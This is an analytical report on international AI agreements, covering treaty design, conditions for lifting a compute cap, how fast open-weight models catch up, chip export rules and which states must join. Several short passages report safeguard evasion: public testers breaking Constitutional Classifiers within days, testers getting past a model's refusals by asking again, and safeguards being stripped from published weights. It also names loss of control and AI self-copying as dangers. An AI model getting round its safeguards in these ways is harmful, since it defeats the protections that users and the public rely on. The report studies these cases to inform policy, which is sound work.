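A state joining the convention must accept at least two of its protocols, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The register in the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* shows that the United States joined in March 1995 but did not accept the protocol on incendiary weapons until January 2009.

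The same register records early complaints about verification. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to check alleged violations, but the negotiators could not agree on it. France and Italy recorded their regret, and France hoped to fill the gap at a later conference. China stated that the lack of verification weakened the convention's binding force. The convention still has no inspectors, which shows that a weakness drafters mean to repair later can last for decades.

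The decision rules explain part of the difference between the two records. One country can block a new weapons protocol, but ozone adjustments can be adopted over a country's objection. The subjects also differ in whether substitutes exist. Countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators because chemical companies developed alternatives, while an army may have no substitute for a weapon it considers useful. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with states outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

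AI resembles both cases. A few large companies make the most advanced models, as a few made most CFCs, but governments fear falling behind each other, as they do with weapons. Limits would be much easier to accept if a safer kind of AI could do the same work, but nobody has yet shown that one exists.

The ozone treaties seem to have been unusually quick compared with other framework conventions. The Montreal Protocol took effect within four months of its parent convention. The climate convention entered into force in 1994, but its Kyoto Protocol followed only in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. One protocol to the biodiversity convention took effect ten years after the convention did, and another took 21 years.

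### A hybrid convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas want a convention with a wide scope but firm duties only on subjects where states already agree. They worry that AI law will otherwise split in two. The United States and its allies might make a treaty on the safety of AI models, with duties light enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded might join a rival treaty, perhaps led by China, that stressed sharing AI's benefits and demanded stricter measures against its risks.

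A single convention could give both groups something. It might contain general promises on safety and sharing benefits, and leave the details to separate protocols. Every member would also have a right to take part in later negotiations, which matters to a country that expects the leading AI powers to make the decisions among themselves.

Delaying the detailed rules can also be useful. Early in a technology's life, governments know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the technology may be too widespread to change easily. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. If negotiators fix the details of a treaty too soon, the parties may have to live with the mistakes for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend. A framework convention lets governments start now and write the detailed rules when they know more.

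Villalobos and Maas concede a good deal to critics of such conventions:

- Vague duties are meant as a minimum, but some governments treat them as all they need to do.
- Protocols may take many years, while AI's risks could be more immediate than those of climate change, and harder to undo.
- States may ratify the convention and then refuse the protocols that would actually limit them.
- The convention may create an illusion that governments have dealt with AI, and so crowd out something better.

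They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and that the same deadlock will probably slow down its protocols.

They propose the hybrid to address these problems. States would ban certain kinds of AI in the convention itself and let an international body check compliance straight away. If full inspections were politically impossible, the parties could start with a basic system that the conference could improve without a protocol. The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Members that met the convention's standards could get access to each other's markets or to certain benefits of AI, much as non-nuclear states get help with nuclear power.

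Set dates would make delay more visible, but they cannot force governments to agree. Rewards are more promising, since a country that cares little about advanced AI risks may still want access to a large market. But rewards work only if the countries that control the markets and the best models join.

The weakest part of the proposal is its estimate of how much states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to 2024 United Nations resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a government can support that phrase without giving anything up. The bans they consider would cover highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse on a wide scale. AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks are now commercial products, so banning systems that plan far ahead would be expensive. The Trump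 administration also opposes any global rules.

A hybrid that states could accept today might therefore have only a few firm duties, such as warning each other about serious incidents, keeping nuclear decisions in human hands and preventing AI from helping terrorists make pathogens. It would still give states a standing conference to negotiate further duties. The Council of Europe's convention does this only in part, because other countries can join only if every party agrees, and many states had little say in its text.

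### Separate bodies that overlap

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, predicted that a regime complex like those for climate change and global health would govern AI, rather than a single institution. Its four main functions would be building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits, and protecting collective security.

They think this arrangement suits AI for three reasons. The jobs are different enough that one organisation would struggle to do them all. Each body can have its own members, so a scientific panel might include every country while a group on military AI included only a few, and companies could join governments in some bodies. Work can also begin without a treaty, and they think treaties on many AI issues would be impossible to negotiate in the short and medium term.

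Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, signed principles for military AI at summits and left warnings about AI incidents to a channel between Washington and Beijing, all without needing an umbrella treaty.

Klein and Patrick also see drawbacks. With nobody in charge, bodies can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. A government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or set up a rival. Klein and Patrick cite the governance of cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left it extremely fragmented.

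The two views are more compatible than they appear. Klein and Patrick count the climate convention and the Montreal Protocol as parts of the regime complex for climate change. An AI framework convention could similarly operate alongside other bodies without needing authority over all of them.

The choice matters most when a rule works only if all the leading developers follow it. Several bodies can publish different advice on testing models without much harm. But if one group of countries capped training at 10^25 operations and another allowed 10^27, developers would have a reason to move to countries in the second group. Separate bodies may therefore be enough for research, standards and sharing benefits, but they may still fail to produce a common limit on training.

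### What would end a limit on AI?

Many governments that accepted a limit on training would probably regard it as temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should end such a limit. The paper's main example is a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO. The parties would relax the limit by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would amount to no limit.

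Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to end an agreement that has succeeded. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and ozone, and found none that set conditions for doing so. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a party gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
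| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made unlimited | Three months | North Korea announced in 2003 that it had left, which many states dispute |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four | Nobody has left |
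| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three | The United States has left twice |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its tenth article requires three.)

A country may be able to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. One party can generally leave a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee can also be a ground for leaving. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement came close to building more advanced AI than the agreement's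 members had.

### Choosing the conditions

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, ranked here from most to least important:

1. **Accuracy.** The parties should relax the limit when AI has become safe enough to develop further, and not before.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty.** A government should keep a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
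4. **Precedent.** States may trust a condition more if it has worked in an earlier treaty.

The ranking depends on what governments believe. Finke assumes that they take AI as seriously as their predecessors took nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic benefits. Governments will accept more intrusion if they are more afraid, as states did when they let in nuclear inspectors. Accuracy comes first because governments that expect larger benefits lose more by keeping a limit that is no longer necessary. Less worried governments might rank sovereignty first.

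Finke then grades several kinds of condition. The grades are one researcher's judgements, but they show how hard it is to satisfy all four criteria.

| What would relax the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the text | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
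| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Research and society are better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limit is easy to check, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limit to end could also spend its last year buying chips and preparing large training runs.

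A different flaw in counting incidents is that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause them on purpose. A period without incidents would not prove much either, because the limit would have stopped developers from building the more capable systems people worried about.

A joint global project would remove much of the race between companies and let governments balance progress against safety research. But if the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

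Better preparation is the only condition rated highly for accuracy, but it is hard to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether AI was safe enough, but the council might weigh unemployment against the risk of disaster differently from some governments, or be more cautious than all of them. Finke suggests that the council could answer narrower questions instead, such as whether researchers can explain a capable model's outputs or prove that the model will meet certain safety requirements.

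Experimental results can also mislead. Finke discusses *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past the filters, and none succeeded on every test question. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If the private test had been the condition for raising a cap, the parties might have raised the cap too soon.

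### Five years, then new conditions

Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

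The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone, under which states did the research first and set limits later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so the limits would come first and the parties would work out later how to relax them.

The design is weak at the end of the fifth year, because a government that wanted the limit to lapse could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's 1998 cut applied unless a large majority stopped it. An AI agreement could also continue by default, although governments would then be more reluctant to sign it. Finke suggests instead that approval by a chosen group of parties could be enough to move to the next phase.

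A fixed cap would also loosen by itself. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, then after five years:

3^5 = 243

A model trained with 10^25 operations in the fifth year could be as capable as one that would have needed 2.4 × 10^27 at the start. Finke accepts that a cap on computing would only slow progress. The parties might therefore have to lower the cap during the five years to keep the same protection.

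### Four months' notice

Under Finke's plan, a state could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre once it had enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one developer has completed a leading data centre in about four. If members had to wait longer than that to leave, the outside country could overtake them.

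Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010, most of which require longer notice.

Finke's calculation assumes that members cannot reliably detect or prevent an outsider's build-up. If members could monitor chips well, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. If construction became faster, four months might be too long.

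The calculation also covers only a threat from outside. A member that already had the necessary chips could spend the four months preparing and begin a banned training run on the day it left. The other members would need time to respond, so a longer notice period would be safer for them. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if every country able to build advanced AI had joined.

### Why a broad limit needs a way out

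The ban on blinding lasers has no end date, and after three decades armies still give up very little by following it. The same is true of the ban on biological weapons, since a country can keep making vaccines indefinitely without wanting such weapons. Parties to these treaties may need to update a list or a definition, but they have no reason to plan for the weapon becoming acceptable.

A limit on AI itself blocks useful applications along with dangerous ones. If advanced AI would raise a country's economic growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year, an agreement that prevented this would cause a loss that grew every year.

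| Years under the limit | How much smaller the economy would be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 per cent |
| 5 | 2.4 per cent |
| 20 | 9.3 per cent |

A government might accept the loss in the first row as cheap insurance. But by the twentieth year it would be losing almost a tenth of its national income, and the ministers who signed the agreement would probably have left office. If the agreement included no way to relax the limit, their successors could only accept the continuing loss or withdraw, and one large country's withdrawal could end the agreement.

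An agreement that limits computing power needs an exit, such as an expiry date, partly because computing power is only a stand-in for danger. Finke suggests that rules on dangerous abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, might not need relaxation conditions, because they would restrict only what states wanted to prevent. But inspectors find abilities much harder to measure than training compute, so these rules may be impossible to enforce even if they could safely be permanent.

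An umbrella treaty could hold both permanent and temporary rules. A protocol against helping terrorists make pathogens could be permanent, while one that capped AI training could expire after five years unless the parties renewed it. If the cap lapsed, or a large country rejected it, the pathogen protocol would stay in force.

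## How fast AI capabilities spread beyond the first developers

An agreement among the countries that build the most capable AI works only until somebody else has AI of similar ability. A newcomer can get it by downloading a model whose developer has published its weights (trained parameters), paying to use a model that stays on the developer's computers, training an equivalent, or stealing one.

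| Route | What the newcomer gets | What it takes | What an agreement among the first developers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying published weights | A complete model | A download | Stop new releases by members, but not recall old ones |
| Renting access | Use of a model under the developer's rules | An account and money | Close most of it by checking customers |
| Training an equivalent | A model of its own | Chips, data and skilled staff | Slow it by limiting chip sales |
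| Theft | A complete model | A hacker or a dishonest employee | Make it harder through security standards |

Renting is the easiest route to close because the developer keeps the model and can cut off a customer at any time. But a customer can also train a new model on the rented model's answers, a method called distillation, which is a cheaper way to build an equivalent.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because anyone can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies. Members of an agreement could promise not to publish dangerous models in future, but this would achieve little without China, because the strongest open-weight models in recent tests come from Chinese companies.

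Theft poses a different problem because the likely members of an agreement include the governments best able to steal. They could promise not to, as the United States and China did for business secrets in 2015, but neither country could prove that the other had kept its promise.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. For each day, its researchers measured the lag from the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

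The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They generously counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required its estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skills separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. AISI used two kinds of test:

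- **Short tasks.** Each model had five attempts at each of 70 problems, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.
- **A long attack.** The models tried to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

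AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders a real company might have. AISI can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

The lag had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, so on this measure it has shrunk. A later result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026, puts GLM-5.3 behind the closed models by 6 to 7 months on cyber tests. The two groups use different tests, so the lag hasn't necessarily grown again.

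Finke cites another Epoch estimate, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This estimate is not fully independent of the others, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones are mostly American. Scher and colleagues similarly think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect the next developer would need a couple of years to catch up if both countries stopped.

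The lags for open-weight models are all short compared with the time treaties take. Even the fast procedure for tightening limits on ozone-depleting chemicals took eight months, from agreement in 1990 to taking effect in 1991.

### Test scores and dangerous abilities

A model that is four months behind on general tests can be much further behind in what it could do for an attacker. One reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch also warns that its figure may be too low, partly because companies sometimes withhold their most capable models.

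Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has uneven abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A model trained this way might pick up the original's general knowledge but learn little about subjects on which the original refuses to help.

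A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had measured. A six-month lag therefore meant a much larger gap in skill after those jumps than before them. AISI does not claim to know whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps as quickly.

In other ways the scores understate the danger from open-weight models. A criminal may get more from a weaker model that always helps than from a stronger one whose developer blocks harmful requests and closes accounts. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking at all, according to The Decoder.

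An attacker also doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the leading models at the time.

### Where the chips are

Most of the advanced chips needed to train an equivalent model seem to be in the United States. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues listed about 500 AI supercomputers and found roughly 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are rough because the list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing power.

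Companies may use chips located in another country. While American rules were unsettled, data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power to train their models, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

Chinese companies can also buy some American chips. The best they may buy is Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the older H100 but has more memory. The United States approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional committee figures reported by Head Topics. Far fewer had arrived by July, when an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

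The Chinese government also has to license the imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries under that system, in August. Each buyer's American licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside the mainland. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under a month if they were all in one place.

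In November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind in making them (The Straits Times). He was defending his government's policy, so his estimate deserves some caution.

### American export rules

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later, partly because Nvidia was designing chips that fell just below them. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some AI models, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

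A January 2026 rule set conditions for selling chips such as the H200 to China. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and buyers must block unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

Renting chips in other countries remained a large gap in US export controls, because the US Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was not an export. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other places.

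The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. At half speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, ten months to perform 10^25 and more than eight years to perform 10^26. Chinese customers can therefore still rent enough for a fairly large model without triggering the rule, but not enough for one of the largest. Sites that work together over a network count as one, so a data centre company can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected buildings.

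Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a middleman who trains a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

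Officials will decide on data-centre licences case by case, so they are not banning renting outright. The rule may face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked this power.

The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's control on exporting model weights. American export law now does much more to stop a Chinese company from training a model than to stop it from copying one.

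### How a compute threshold wears out

Even perfect control of chips would not stop a fixed compute threshold from loosening as training becomes more efficient. How long it lasts depends on the pace. Suppose that some dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the capability needs 10^26 ÷ g^t operations. It needs only 10^24, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would normally allow, when g^t reaches 100:

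t = ln(100) ÷ ln(g)

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | Models from 2012 to 2023, basic training only |
| 6 | 2.6 | Top of a range of 2 to 6 |
| 16 | 1.7 | Models from 2023 to 2025, low estimate |
| 60 | 1.1 | Models from 2023 to 2025, high estimate |

The starting figure of 10^26 is only illustrative, but the range of g affects how often negotiators would need to review a treaty's threshold. With a review every two years, the threshold would be out of date by only a factor of 9 at each review if g is 3, but by a factor of 3,600 if g is 60.

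Recent models suggest that the computing needed to reach a given capability can fall quickly. Epoch gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a capability score of 150.0 and a speculative training compute of 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 less than six months later, with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh as many.

### Why the estimates disagree

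The lowest figure in the table comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, as summarised in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. That figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. MIRI looked at newer models and included the later stages, in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. It drew a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing, and estimated 16× to 60× per year.

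Choosing the most efficient models can exaggerate progress if some of them score better on tests than they perform in real use. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one commenter found yearly gains of 16× to 26× plausible for benchmark scores, but thought they overstated progress in the underlying methods.

The figure of 6 is the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to compare models directly by looking for newer ones that matched older ones with less computing. The yearly reductions in computing ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because it has so few data points.

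Some of the disagreement is about what drives AI progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a treaty that banned research into algorithms would not affect most of the improvement.

The gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but finds that the gain could be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, for very small models trained with around 10^16 operations. It also attributes 72 per cent of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the move to the transformer. If progress comes in a few large jumps, a yearly average is a poor guide to when the next will come.

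A treaty that limits training might also slow the improvements that make the limit less effective over time, because developers find many of those improvements by running large experiments. We can't estimate the size of this effect from data on an unrestricted industry.

### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975.

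Knowledge of how to design a nuclear bomb spread much faster than the bombs themselves. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the American design to the Soviet Union in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in less than three years, but had no plutonium to build it with.

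The obstacle to building nuclear weapons was the fissile material, which required large plants that were expensive and hard to hide. Technical progress weakened this obstacle, because centrifuges use far less electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1940s and so are easier to conceal. But the amount of material needed for a weapon has changed little, and inspectors have used the same figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades. The computing needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, may fall threefold a year. If the plutonium figure had fallen that fast, it would have dropped below a gram in nine years.

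Several countries that could have built a nuclear bomb decided not to, partly because an ally promised to protect them or because they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Training an advanced model is the part of AI most like making plutonium, because it requires scarce equipment in large buildings. But once a model is trained, anyone who steals it or downloads a published copy can use it the same day, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has years of industrial work to do.

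### What may stay scarce

The most capable systems could still remain in a few countries for a long time, because the leaders are increasing their computing too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and the computing they use has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued for two years, the largest runs would use about 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

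Suppose a second developer has a hundredth of the leader's computing, increases it at the same rate and uses equally good methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the leader's effective computing grows 15-fold a year, and the second developer stays behind by:

ln(100) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 1.7 years

That is much longer than the lags Epoch and AISI measured, but they measured the best Chinese companies, which have far more chips than most countries could get. A country with no large data centres and no access to rented ones would be even further behind, unless it could copy a model.

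How much protection a lead gives depends on the danger. If the fear is that one army's AI will outperform another's, a lead of 1.7 years could be decisive, because the danger depends on who is ahead. The danger that AI will help someone make a pathogen depends instead on when the first good enough model becomes available to copy. By then, the model may not take much equipment to run. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

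## Which states an agreement must include

How much the spread of AI affects who must join an agreement depends on the danger. Only a country with nuclear weapons can let software launch them, however many countries have good AI. But a small group with a laboratory might use a downloaded model to make a pathogen, so an agreement to prevent this may need almost every government in the world.

### The weakest-link problem

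If ten landowners on a low island each build a stretch of the sea wall, and nine build three metres high but the tenth builds only one metre high, a two-metre flood will cover everyone's land.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) contrasted this weakest-link rule with two other ways separate efforts can combine. In the table, x is each participant's effort.

| Rule | Protection for everyone | Result if nine make an effort of 3 and one makes an effort of 1 | Example |
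|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The sum of all the x's | 28 | Cutting air pollution |
| Weakest link | The smallest x | 1 | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | The largest x | 3 | Deflecting an asteroid |

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because travellers could carry the virus back into a country that had got rid of it. In 1960 a World Health Organization conference urged all affected countries to run their vaccination campaigns at the same time. Brazil, which had the most cases in the Americas, and many African countries declined to start. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on what malaria campaigns can learn from smallpox, dedicated funding from 1967 was critical in persuading countries to do more. The last natural case was in 1977.

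Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared task less under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets everyone's protection, than under the summation rule, where contributions add up. A landowner who skimps on his part of a shared sea wall floods his own house too. This is encouraging for agreements that every state must join, but it assumes that everyone wants the wall and is able to build it. A poor government may want to supervise its laboratories but lack the staff, and another government may not believe in the danger.

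The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* As Anomaly explains in *Book Review* (2009), Barrett thought failed states could be the weak links in a global effort, which gives other countries a selfish reason to help them.

Barrett called another type of problem mutual restraint, in which countries must refrain from doing something. His table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, puts securing nuclear materials under weakest links and nuclear non-proliferation under mutual restraint. Other countries may be able to secure a badly guarded store of plutonium just by paying for better locks and trained guards, but they have to give a government that has decided to build a bomb a reason to stop.

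AI involves both kinds of problem, and some best-shot problems as well. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts suggested that working out how to make advanced AI safe was a best-shot problem, because one country could find the answer for everyone. But it classed avoiding a race to build such AI as a problem of mutual restraint, because no country can hold back on behalf of the others.

### A rule for membership

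Some harms are within the reach of only a few countries. The United States and Russia could negotiate the START treaties alone because they owned most of the world's nuclear warheads. A treaty against smuggling nuclear material needs far more members, since smugglers can look for the most poorly guarded stockpile.

The difference suggests a rule. An agreement fully covers a danger only if everyone able to cause the harm alone is either under a member's control or unable to get the means. Let C be everyone who could cause the harm if they had the means, M everyone whom the members control, and D everyone to whom the members can deny the means. Then every part of C must fall within M or D:

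C ⊆ M ∪ D

Suppose 30 countries could train a dangerous model if they had enough chips. Five of them sign an agreement, and together they can keep chips from 20 of the others. The remaining five can still cause the harm, so the members must persuade them to join or find another way to deny them the means. As outsiders learn to make their own chips, the members can keep chips from fewer countries, and as training gets cheaper, more countries could train a dangerous model.

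An agreement that falls short of this rule can still be worth having. Suppose each of 193 countries has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting someone release a dangerous pathogen. The chance of at least one release somewhere is:

1 − 0.99^193 ≈ 86 per cent

If 190 countries joined an agreement and cut their own risk to 0.01 per cent, the chance would be:

1 − (0.9999^190 × 0.99^3) ≈ 5 per cent

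The three states outside the agreement would account for more than half of the remaining risk, but the world would be much safer. These numbers are invented, and they assume that no group moves its work to one of those states. If groups could easily do so, the agreement would achieve much less. Partial membership is therefore more useful for activities that are hard to relocate, such as running a specialised laboratory, than for renting computing power, which a customer can do from another continent.

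### Five dangers, five memberships

The table applies the rule to five dangers. The entries are judgements, especially those about the future.

| Danger | Who could cause it now | Who could once AI has spread | Smallest useful membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | The nine nuclear-armed countries | The same nine | Two nuclear-armed rivals; all nine for full coverage |
| Autonomous weapons | Countries with advanced drone industries, and the forces they supply | Most armies and many armed groups | Armies that might fight each other, plus the main exporters |
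| AI-assisted pathogens | State weapons programmes and perhaps a few skilled groups | Many more small groups | Nearly every country, unless suppliers of DNA and equipment can stop the rest |
| AI-driven cyberattacks | Governments and criminal gangs | Almost anyone with a computer | Rival governments for state attacks; nearly every country for crime |
| Loss of control | A few developers, mostly in the United States and China | Any developer with enough chips, and possibly anyone with a copied model | The United States, China and the chip-making countries, for as long as they can deny chips to others |

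AI in nuclear command is the easiest danger to cover with a small agreement. A promise between the United States and China makes an accidental war between them less likely, whatever other countries do. It would not prevent a false alarm from starting a war between India and Pakistan. The nine nuclear-armed countries form 36 pairs, but only a few of these are hostile enough to need their own agreement.

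With autonomous weapons, two neighbouring armies could each agree to keep a human in control because the other did. That wouldn't restrain armed groups, so exporters would also have to stop selling them the weapons. An export ban would help less as software improved, since a group might add free targeting software to an ordinary commercial drone.

Agreements on pathogens and cybercrime need the most member states because private groups can cause the harm. Jake Sullivan, the former American national security adviser, warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks, new biological weapons and armed drones, which would threaten both the United States and China. A terrorist group cannot join a treaty, so the treaty has to rely on the government of whichever country the group operates in.

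For pathogens, a smaller group of countries might be enough if it included every supplier of made-to-order DNA. Hackers depend on no such supplier.

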